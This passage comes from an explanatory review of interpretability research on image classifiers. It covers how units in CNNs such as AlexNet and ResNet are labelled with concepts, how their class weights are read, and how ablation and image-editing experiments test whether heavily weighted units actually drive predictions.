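Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network can also learn from units mixed by rotation. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365 and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so it doesn't depend on having units that match human concepts. But training produces many more such units than chance would.

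The rotation test is good evidence that units are worth naming, but it compares them only with random mixtures, and carefully chosen mixtures might be easier to name. The test also showed that judging by eye can mislead. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated a random mixture looked consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole collection was lower than the best single unit's.

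Some common training methods may make units harder to name. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They guess that batch normalisation makes it easy for the network to rotate its units as it learns.

### From named units to named weights

Once the units have names, one can read a list of class weights as a list of concepts. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, did this for linear SVMs on the pooled values of two 152-layer ResNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places. For the action "walking the dog", the three highest-weighted units in the ImageNet network were two dog detectors and a person detector. For the scene "picnic area", the top three in the Places network detected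 plants, grass and fences.

They also explained single predictions by ranking the units by weight times pooled value. An SVM classified a picture of gardening as "cutting vegetables", and one of the top-ranked units was a table detector that had responded to the ground. The weights alone could not have revealed this mistake, because the weight on "table" is reasonable for cutting vegetables. In a correctly classified picture of someone riding a horse, the top units were detectors for horses, fences and dogs. The dog detector may also respond to horses.

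Barberan and colleagues go from single units to whole concepts. They label every unit of a NeuroView network with Network Dissection and then, for each class, add up the weights of all units with the same label. In their VGG11 version, trained on Places10, the five largest totals on each side for two of the classes were:

| Class | Largest total for | Others for | Largest total against | Others against |
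|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballroom | chequered | airplane, floor, black, hair | sky | crosswalk, bus, balcony, ceiling |
| Barn | sky | hair, balcony, striped, bus | grid | chequered, body, airplane, painting |

Some of this makes sense, since photographs of barns usually include sky and photographs of ballrooms don't. But "airplane" units count for a ballroom, "bus" units count for a barn, and "ceiling" units count against a ballroom, even though every ballroom has a ceiling. The labels may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues' journal paper shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to white ellipsoids as well as to jets, and ballrooms have plenty of round white lamps. The weights also compare classes, so "ceiling" might count against a ballroom if ceilings are more prominent in another indoor class. Or the "ceiling" units could be suppressors that correct the response of other units. We can't tell from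 the totals which of these explanations is right.

Mislabelled units make these totals wrong. Suppose four units are labelled "chequered" and have ballroom weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3, for a total of 1.6. If the first one actually responds to windows, the correct totals are 0.8 for "chequered" and 0.8 for "windows", and "chequered" may no longer lead the list. Raters rejected texture labels more often than any other kind in AlexNet's last layer, which is a reason to be cautious about the main entry for ballrooms. Barberan and colleagues also label every unit with its best-matching concept and mention no minimum IoU, so a unit's full weight may count towards a concept it matches very poorly.

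Adding up weights by label causes problems even if every label is right. Twenty "sky" units with a weight of 0.1 each total 2, which ranks above a single "chandelier" unit with a weight of 1.5, so the ranking partly reflects how many units share a label. Weights of +2 and −2 also cancel to a total of zero. Reporting the number of units and separate positive and negative sums would be more informative, as would adding up centred contributions instead of weights.

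### Labels made of several concepts

Network Dissection labels each unit with one concept, even if several fit. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allow labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. These labels also have masks, so we can compute the IoU as before. For example, the mask for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" contains every pixel labelled water or river except the blue ones.

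There are too many combinations to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They start with the best single concepts, extend each by one concept in every possible way, keep the ten combinations with the highest IoU, and repeat until the label reaches the chosen maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The average IoU was 0.059 when labels used one concept and 0.099 when they used up to ten. Some of this rise is automatic, because searching more candidate labels can hardly produce a worse best match. But the longer labels also correct mistakes. With one concept, the label for unit 106 was "bullring". With ten, it combined bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places and excluded football fields, and the unit's IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. The unit responds to sports grounds in general,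 so someone who relied on the short label would have wrongly concluded that the network detects bullrings specifically.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination. In most of these, the words in the label were related, as with towers or bathrooms. In others, the concepts only looked alike. One unit's label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails, a feature Broden has no word for. The remaining 31% of the units responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*. Deciding what counts as unrelated is subjective, but nearly a third of the units is too large a share to ignore when reading class weights.

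Beam search can miss the best label because it discards combinations that look poor but would become good with one more concept. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) avoid this by calculating an upper limit on the IoU that extensions of each partial label could reach. If some other label is sure to reach a higher IoU than this limit, the search can safely drop the partial label and all its extensions. The remaining labels are few enough to search completely, at least for labels of up to three concepts.

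With Broden's overlapping concepts, beam search missed the optimal label for 9% of the units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The optimal labels raised IoU only slightly, from an average of 0.073 to 0.077 for the ResNet units where the two labels differed. Imperfect search therefore explains little of why labels fit badly, and even the best three-concept label leaves most of the area unmatched.

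The optimal labels are sometimes also more useful because they avoid unsupported implications. Beam search labeled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The collection contains no ball pit in a dining room, so there is no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but doesn't suggest that the unit ignores those ball pits.

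### Choosing the pictures and the words

A label also depends on the images used to find it. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, studied a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species. When they searched for labels using an annotated collection of everyday scenes, the best-matching concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22. These labels correctly described what the units responded to in the unfamiliar scenes, but they explain little about how the network recognises birds, since the bird photographs contain no pool tables.

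The alternative needs no annotated collection. The user writes a list of concepts, which for the bird network could include species, colours and body parts. A segmentation model, a network that outlines whatever a text describes, then marks these concepts in any set of images. In a study, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in a label were relevant to the task, from 1 for none to 5 for all. Labels made this way averaged 4.3, while those from the everyday scenes averaged 1.5.

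On a scene classifier, for which human annotations exist, labels from the segmentation model and labels from the annotations had similar IoUs but often differed in wording. La Rosa and Gilpin divided each unit's responses into five ranges by strength. In the strongest range, only 56% of the segmentation model's labels matched those from the annotations. Some of the differences are minor, such as "video player" instead of "CD player", but they still affect concept totals, because units that respond to the same thing would be counted under two different concepts.

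### Detectors that respond to other things

A unit can have a high IoU for a concept and still respond strongly to many other things. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined the units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection labels "bus". They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus classes, and looked at the 100 that activated each unit most strongly. At most 58 of a unit's 100 photographs were of buses, and none were for the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet.

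They conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion depends on how strictly a detector is defined. Only 0.3% of the photographs were of buses, but one of the best-matching units in VGG-16 had 45 buses among its top 100 photographs, 150 times as many as expected by chance. And because ImageNet gives each photograph one class, a response to a street scene with a bus in the background counts as an error. A large weight on such a unit is evidence that buses matter to a class, but it is also evidence for whatever else activates the unit.

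Units can also miss most examples of their supposed concept. Gale and colleagues describe a unit in one of AlexNet's fully connected layers for which 59 of the 60 most activating images show monarch butterflies. Of the 1,241 butterfly images, about 95% produced a weaker response than these 60, and 72 produced none. Someone who saw only the top images would think the unit was an almost perfect butterfly detector.

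### The weaker responses

The class weight applies to a unit's whole range of responses, but Network Dissection uses only the 0.5% of positions where the unit responds most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this kind of restriction leaves out. They set each unit of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image, in either direction. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the unit and calculated the share of the total change that came from the top-ranked images.

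| Images included | Share of a unit's effect, average of all layers | Share in the last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the strongest responses matters more than an average one, but there are so few that together they account for little of the total. This is a problem because weaker responses often have a different cause. For example, unit 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so labels based on the top images miss the dogs.

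Suppose unit 136, labelled "snow", had a large positive weight for a breed of sled dog. The weight might come from the unit's response to the snow around the dog, which would make it a spurious feature, or from its response to dogs. The label alone would make the first explanation seem right, and an engineer who tried to remove the supposed fault might damage the network's ability to recognise the animal.

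Oikarinen and Weng address this by describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as a large amount of "snow" plus a smaller amount of "dog". A model that matches images with text estimates how likely each concept is to be present in each image. They then fit the weights with the elastic-net solver of Wong and colleagues, which is also used to shorten the list of units for a class, and reduce the list to at most ten concepts per unit.

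A good description of a unit should let a reader predict how strongly the unit will respond to a new image. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.12 for predictions from Network Dissection's labels and 0.38 for predictions from weighted sums. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the average correlations were 0.20 and 0.44.

A harder test replaces the unit's values with the predicted ones and measures how well this preserves the network's loss on each image. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always using the unit's average would score 0. Network Dissection's labels scored 0.02 and the weighted sums 0.07. These scores understate how good the descriptions are, because they are also lowered by errors in the model that judges which concepts an image contains. But they are so low that even a correct name for a unit should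 not be treated as an explanation of what the unit contributes.

*Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) uses generated pictures to study a unit across its whole range of values. It connects the second-to-last layer of a classifier to an image generator through a linear mapping. Starting from the layer's values for one image, it moves a single unit from its lowest to its highest observed value and generates a picture at each step. The pictures show what changes with the unit, such as ears becoming longer or fur becoming darker, rather than giving the unit a one-word label. They also depend on what the generator has learned, so a change in the picture may not come entirely from the unit.

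### Sparse autoencoders

If many units are mixed, better labels won't be enough, and replacing the units may work better. One explanation for mixed units is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more patterns than it has units by using a particular combination of units for each pattern. The rotation test isn't evidence against superposition, because it tried only random combinations.

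A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that looks for such combinations. Its first half turns the values of a layer into a longer list of numbers, the features, and its second half reconstructs the original values from that list. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so that only a few are active for any one image. If $F_k$ is the pooled value of unit $k$, the result has the form

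$$F_k \approx m_k+\sum_j a_j\,d_{jk}$$

where $a_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the image, $d_{jk}$ is how much the feature adds to unit $k$, and $m_k$ is a constant. Substituting this into the formula for the logit gives each feature a class weight of its own:

$$v_{cj}=\sum_k w_{ck}\,d_{jk}$$

These weights come from the original classifier, whereas NeuroView and QPM require retraining it. They could also correct some of the misleading weights discussed earlier. In the example with patterned curtains, a bed adds 1 to the "bed" unit, while patterned cloth adds 3 to each of the "bed" and "cloth" units. The bedroom class gives the "bed" unit a weight of 1 and the "cloth" unit a weight of −1. An autoencoder that found separate features for beds and patterned cloth would give the bed feature a weight of 1 × 1 = 1 and the cloth feature a weight of 1 × 3 − 1 × 3 = 0, so cloth would no longer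 seem to count against a bedroom.

Experiments are needed to show whether an autoencoder finds such patterns in a real image classifier. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that their scores are low largely because many units have no simple description, and they suggest applying their method to sparse autoencoder features instead. The evidence they cite comes from language models. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) leave sparse autoencoders out of their comparison, arguing that these serve a different purpose and aren't designed to capture where in an image a concept appears.

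The features give only an approximate reconstruction, and whatever it leaves out can still affect the logit through the original weights. The researcher also has to choose the number of features and the strength of the penalty, and using more features may split a single "dog" feature into several breeds. Someone still has to label the features, with the same risks of a missing word, an unsuitable set of images or too much attention to the strongest responses.

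## Does changing a heavily weighted unit change the prediction?

Setting a unit in the last layer of a ResNet to zero subtracts the unit's pooled value times its weight for that class from each class's logit. In the toy photograph of the one-room flat, zeroing the "bed" unit takes the bedroom logit from 2.5 to −0.5 and the kitchen logit from 0.5 to 1.5, so the prediction becomes kitchen.

A large weight doesn't guarantee this result, though. Suppose the network has four identical bed units, each with a weight of 0.375 for "bedroom" and −0.125 for "kitchen". Removing one of them leaves logits of 1.75 and 0.75, so the network still classifies the flat as a bedroom. Someone who tested the four units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

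Most experiments of this kind don't use class weights. Researchers remove units one by one, measure the damage, and call the units whose removal does the most damage important. This can show that a few units support a class, but not whether those units have the largest weights for it. To test the weights, researchers have to choose units by weight first and then check whether changing them has the expected effect. Several of the best-known ablation studies used AlexNet or VGG-16, which have fully connected layers between the convolutional units and the class scores, so those units have no class weights to test.

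### The dispute over selective units

A unit that responds to only one class looks like an obvious candidate for an important unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average response to all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. If the three classes of the toy network are equally common, the "bed" unit averages 1.8 in bedrooms and 0.15 elsewhere, so its index is 0.85.

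Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in the network's loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, without convolutions, the correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers produced nearly all of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units to understand a network could be misleading, but they measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as beds.

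The results also depend on the value that replaces the unit's output. In the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing the output with its average did significantly more damage than replacing it with zero, perhaps because many units output zero on most images, which makes zero a more typical value for them than their average. In a last layer with class weights, setting a unit to zero removes its whole contribution to the logit, while setting it to its average removes the difference between that contribution and its average over images.

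Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides large losses in individual classes. They studied an AlexNet trained on Places365, in which unit 115 of the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

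Each class has only 200 validation images, so the largest drop in accuracy among the 365 classes will always look large, partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random mixtures of units. Removing a mixture caused a smaller largest drop than removing a real unit, so chance alone doesn't explain the losses.

They also confirmed the earlier result that removing a more selective unit does less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage to the class that unit affects most. The two groups' findings are therefore compatible. Per-class accuracy is the better measure for someone reading class weights, because each weight belongs to one class.

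What a unit responds to partly predicts which class its removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict this class, and tested it on units from two others. It was right for 38.7% of units when it used their overlap with labelled concepts and for 38.1% when it used their selectivity for each class. Both results are far better than guessing among 365 classes, though the classifier was still wrong for most units.

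### What networks can do without

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that ablation shows how losing a unit affects a network that had it throughout training, but can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. Better measurement can't remove this limitation. And if several units do the same job, as in the example with four bed units, removing one makes the job look unimportant.

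Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training by adding a loss term that penalises or rewards the average selectivity of the units. Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when selectivity fell almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites these results when it suggests that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding a network.

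That goes further than the experiment does, because an ordinary network that has selective units may still depend on them, even though a network trained without them doesn't need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tested where and when an ordinary ResNet-50 depends on its selective units. At different points in training, they removed growing numbers of units, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones throughout training, although the selective units mattered more in the first few passes through the images than later. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage throughout.

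This last group produces the pooled values that a ResNet's class weights multiply. The evidence that selective units are dispensable therefore comes mostly from layers whose units have no class weights. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in late layers either, but they removed single units. Ranadive and colleagues removed many together, which gives redundant units less chance to compensate for one another. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* also removed units in groups. The more strongly images activated a network's face-selective units, the more silencing those units impaired recognition, with a correlation of −0.61.

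### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how much of a class depends on a small group. They used a VGG-16 trained on Places365, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they removed every unit in turn and ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell on the training images. Then they removed whole groups and measured accuracy on validation images. The task was to tell the class from all other scenes, balanced so that guessing gives 50%. The results for ski resorts were:

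| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

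If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, the drop in balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5% means that it goes from recognising about 63% of ski resorts to about 7%. Some of this drop is built into the method, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for the harm their removal does. Measuring on separate images guards against units that ranked highly by chance, but doesn't change that. The 77.7% accuracy with only those 20 units kept is more informative, because a unit can be damaging to remove without being much use on its own, and the ranking didn't ensure that 20 units would be nearly enough.

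Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched human concepts better than units important to one class or none. A unit that detects snow, a concept with a simple name, can help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, while a unit that helps only with ski resorts may respond to a mixture of features that has no name.

The ranking reflects the units' total effect through VGG-16's fully connected layers, so none of this tests class weights. Repeating the experiment on a ResNet, with the units ranked by class weight or centred contribution, would show whether the weights identify the 20 units that matter.

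### Choosing units by weight

Wong and colleagues' comparison of short and long lists came close to such a test. They set the ten largest weights of each class to zero, which lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by about 19 points.

In other parts of a network, the size of a weight is a poorer guide to its effect. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked individual connections by absolute weight and by how much accuracy changed when they set the connection to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their connections, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings. Some ways of disturbing the heaviest tenth as a group lowered accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for the same number of random connections, but about a third of these heavy connections had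 minimal impact.

These figures don't carry over directly to class weights, because Chen and colleagues ranked connections from all layers together by raw size, including those inside the filters. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a large weight is an important one.

The 512 units that Mu and Andreas labelled are in the last layer of a ResNet-18, so each has a weight for each class. For several scene classes, they listed the units with the largest weights and looked for one whose label seemed out of place. They then edited a photograph by hand to make that unit respond more or less strongly, and checked whether the prediction changed as expected from the unit's weight.

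For "swimming hole", the heavily weighted units respond to water, foliage and rivers, and one of them responds specifically to water that isn't blue. When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto". For "clean room", one of the heavily weighted units also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

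Mu and Andreas showed the same edited pictures to an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365. The blue water caused the same mistake in many of the networks, but the igloo's effect did not carry over across them. They infer that the link between swimming holes and non-blue water comes from the training photographs, while the igloo's effect is a quirk of one network.

This is a better test of weights than any of the ablation studies, because the weight and the label together led to an expectation that could have proved wrong. It still leaves some doubt about whether this unit caused the change, since blue water changes many units at once and the edited picture may simply look more like a grotto. One could test this by keeping the blue water, forcing the unit back to its original value, and seeing whether the prediction returns to "swimming hole". The results also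 depended on the edit. If the pasted object was too small, the network usually still predicted the original class. The igloo worked quite reliably at other sizes and positions, while an edit meant to change the prediction from street to fire escape was less reliable. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often an edit based on the weights would succeed.

Wong and colleagues did measure a success rate, though for text. They took sentences that a classifier had labeled positive, picked a feature with a nonzero weight, and replaced a word that raised the feature with one that lowered it, such as "likable" with "irritating". This flipped the sparse classifier's prediction in 73.1% of cases and the dense classifier's in 52.2%. Some flips are correct, since calling a film irritating instead of likable makes the sentence negative. The difference between the classifiers is more informative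 because it suggests that single features have more control over the sparse one. Edited photographs showed a similar pattern. Adding a chain-link fence consistently made the sparse classifier predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel", but these edits changed the original dense layer's prediction only in some cases.

The sign of a weight can be harder to test than its size. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) split the last layer's units by the sign of their weight for the predicted class and reconstructed a picture from each group. In photographs of birds and pets, both pictures contained the animal and the background in similar proportions. The signed sum of the two pictures concentrated on the animal.

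If these pictures are accurate, many negative weights subtract background that the positively weighted units also respond to, rather than marking evidence against the class. The "cloth" unit in the earlier example cancelled patterned curtains in this way. Removing a negatively weighted unit could then make the network worse at recognising the class. However, the evidence is indirect, because Shu tuned the reconstruction method to reproduce whole photographs, which may favour pictures that contain the whole scene.

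### Repairing a mistake with one feature

Another way to test whether a single unit can change a prediction is to try to correct a mistake. For over 30% of the ImageNet photographs that their sparse classifier got wrong, Wong and colleagues could restore the right answer by setting one feature to zero.

Removing a feature reverses the order of two classes if its contribution to the difference between their logits is larger than the wrong class's lead. In the toy network, suppose a photograph of a bedroom with a large stove has pooled values of 1 for "bed" and 1.5 for "stove". The kitchen logit is 1.75 and the bedroom logit is 0.75, so the network wrongly predicts "kitchen" by a margin of 1. The stove feature contributes (1.5 + 0.5) × 1.5 = 3 to that margin, so removing it puts bedroom ahead by 2.

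Such a repair could be a numerical coincidence, so Wong and colleagues checked whether the features responded to something people could see. They showed online workers a misclassified photograph with two synthetic patterns, one for the most active feature of the predicted class and one for that of the true class. The workers, who didn't know either class, judged that the predicted class's pattern was present in 70.7% of the photographs and matched better than the true class's pattern in 60.1%. When a random feature replaced the predicted class's feature, these figures fell to 16.6% and 10.6%. In one case the feature responded to red tips, which the classifier associated with maracas.

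So the network often made its mistake because of something that really was in the picture. This is useful for diagnosis, but it can't correct new predictions, since one has to know the right answer to know that a repair is needed. Zeroing the "red tips" feature for all photographs would presumably make the network worse at recognizing maracas. Wong and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips instead. The 30% figure applies only to the sparse classifier. In a dense layer, where the decision is spread over many small contributions, changing a single feature would probably repair fewer mistakes.

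### Removing a colour

Barberan and colleagues tested NeuroView by changing colours. They took validation photographs from their ten Places classes, set the red, green or blue values of every pixel to zero, and measured accuracy again. For the NeuroView version of VGG11, the results for five classes were:

| Class | Unchanged | Without red | Without green | Without blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn | 94% | 63% | 17% | 77% |
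| Aquarium | 91% | 98% | 85% | 89% |
| Ballroom | 88% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Baseball field | 98% | 64% | 0% | 53% |
| Badlands | 90% | 25% | 1% | 57% |

Surprisingly, aquariums became easier to recognise without red. In the standard VGG11, accuracy on aquariums fell from 88% to 84% without red, and to 18% without green.

Barberan and colleagues give two explanations. One is that removing red makes the pictures bluer and therefore more like a typical aquarium. The other is that NeuroView relies on texture more than colour for this class, because removing green or blue did little harm. These explanations conflict, because making the picture bluer shouldn't help much if colour hardly matters. The first also fits poorly with the drop of only two points when blue was removed. Removing blue should hurt more than that if the network relies on it to recognise aquariums.

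A simpler explanation for the rise to 98% may be that the network answers "aquarium" more readily without red. The accuracy for a class counts only photographs of that class, so a network that called every bluish picture an aquarium would score 100% on aquariums. Without red, accuracy fell in all four of the other classes in the table. A count of the network's wrong answers would show whether it was calling many of those barns and badlands aquariums.

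The explanation for ballrooms has a similar weakness. Accuracy on ballrooms rose by one point when blue was removed. With 200 validation images per class, that would be two photographs. Barberan and colleagues connect the rise to the "sky" units, which have the largest negative total for "ballroom", since sky can contain blue. By the same reasoning, removing blue should seriously harm accuracy on barns, for which "sky" has the largest *positive* total, but it did less harm than removing red or green.

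Someone who already knows the result can nearly always find a weight or a label that fits it, and would have found a different one for a different result. The colour test would be much stronger if the researchers had first used the weights to predict which classes would lose accuracy when each colour was removed, and then compared those predictions with the results. Checking whether the units in question changed would also help. Removing a colour alters units in every layer and produces pictures unlike anything in training, so a fall in accuracy can have many causes besides the weight under discussion.

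### Signed contributions in ResNet-50

Most units in a ResNet have no class weight to test. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measure a unit's signed effect on the output directly, in any layer and for one image at a time.

They use a method called Integrated Gradients. A plain gradient can be misleading for larger changes in a unit. Suppose the logit is max(0, $h$ − 1), where $h$ is the unit's value, so that the unit has no effect until it exceeds 1. At $h$ = 3 the gradient is 1, and multiplying it by the unit's value gives 3. But reducing the unit from 3 to 0 would lower the logit only from 2 to 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole path from a baseline to the actual value. In one of the versions that Melander and colleagues describe, the contribution of unit $j$ is

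$$C_j=(h_j-h'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y\bigl(\mathbf h'+t(\mathbf h-\mathbf h')\bigr)}{\partial h_j}\,dt$$

where $y$ is the output of interest, $\mathbf h$ contains the layer's values for the image and $\mathbf h'$ those for the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the contribution is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. The contributions of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

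In the last layer of a ResNet, the gradient is constant, and the contribution measured from zero is the class weight times the pooled value. Since pooled values after ReLU are never negative, any nonzero contribution there has the same sign as the class weight. This isn't true in earlier layers, because later units can reverse an early unit's effect. Melander and colleagues stress that the sign of a contribution describes the net effect on the output, not the sign of any weight. An early unit can raise a logit at one place in the image and lower it at another.

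They computed contributions to the highest logit for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the early layers of ResNet-50, units with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This link weakened with depth, so units in later layers increasingly either raised the logit or lowered it, rather than doing both across images. In every layer, fewer units contributed substantially to an image's highest logit than were active on that image. A unit's strong response is therefore poor evidence that the network used what the unit detected.

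Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of units that tend to push the output together. For each class, they took the group whose strength best matched the presence of that class, removed its main units and measured the effect. For the spider class "black widow", removing 2% of the units greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left most other classes largely intact. Across classes, it took fewer removals to eliminate a class using groups found from contributions than using groups found from activations. This supports using contributions as a guide to what the network uses, but it supports using class weights only in the last layer, where weights and contributions are directly related.

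A positive contribution to the highest logit doesn't prove that a unit favoured the winning class, since the unit may have raised every logit equally. Measuring contributions to the difference between two logits avoids this problem. Melander and colleagues' method can measure what lowers a class's score, but they built their groups only from positive contributions, so their experiments don't yet show which units jointly lower a class's score.

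## How do networks trained on scenes differ from networks trained on objects?

Training images can affect class weights by changing what the units respond to, or by changing the weights on units that stay the same. Suppose an engineer retrains only the linear layer of the toy network, using photographs from a city where most people live in one-room flats. The "stove" unit still responds to stoves, but its weight for "bedroom" rises because many pictures labelled "bedroom" now contain a stove. If the engineer instead retrains the whole network on photographs of dogs, the filter behind the "stove" unit changes too, and the unit may come to respond to muzzles. Its weights would then show how much muzzles count toward each class, so comparing them with the old weights would reveal nothing about stoves.

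Training from scratch changes units and weights together, so comparing it with training new weights on old units gives an idea of how much the units matter. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reports both results for 205 scene classes. An AlexNet trained from scratch on Places reached 50.0% accuracy. A linear SVM using features from an AlexNet trained to name objects in ImageNet reached 40.8% on the same test images, about four fifths of that accuracy.

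### The same architecture on two collections

The two AlexNets have the same layers, with 256 units in the last convolutional layer, which makes the comparison cleaner than most. But their training data differ in more than subject, because the Places network learned from nearly twice as many photographs and far fewer classes.

Zhou and colleagues first checked where in the network the difference arises. They ran about 200,000 photographs through both networks, roughly half from ImageNet and half from SUN, a scene collection. For each layer, they took the 100 photographs that produced the strongest average response. In the second pooling layer, 55% of these came from ImageNet for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In the last layer before the class scores, the shares were 78% and 24%. The early layers of the two networks respond most strongly to similar pictures, and clear differences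 begin at the fourth convolutional layer.

To find out which part of a picture a unit depends on, they covered a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, measured how much the unit's response changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions per picture. They averaged the results over the pictures that activated the unit most. The filter sizes would allow a unit in the last convolutional layer to depend on a region 195 pixels wide, but the measured regions averaged 72 pixels in the scene network and 70 in the object network. Region size therefore wouldn't explain why one network had more units for whole objects than the other.

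Online workers then named each unit after looking at 60 pictures, cropped to the region that caused the response. They described in their own words what the pictures had in common, marked those that didn't fit, and assigned the description to one of six types: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To compare the types, Zhou and colleagues kept only units for which more than 75% of the pictures fitted the description, about 60% of each layer.

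The scene network had more units for objects and scenes, and the object network had more for colours, simple elements and object parts. In the scene network's last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different kind. In a later, stricter check, reported in the journal version of *Network Dissection*, Zhou and colleagues counted 114 object units among the 194 units with a valid human description. The objects detected by the object network tended to reflect its training classes. ImageNet has many animal classes, and 15 units responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, such as legs.

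### Objects as the parts of scenes

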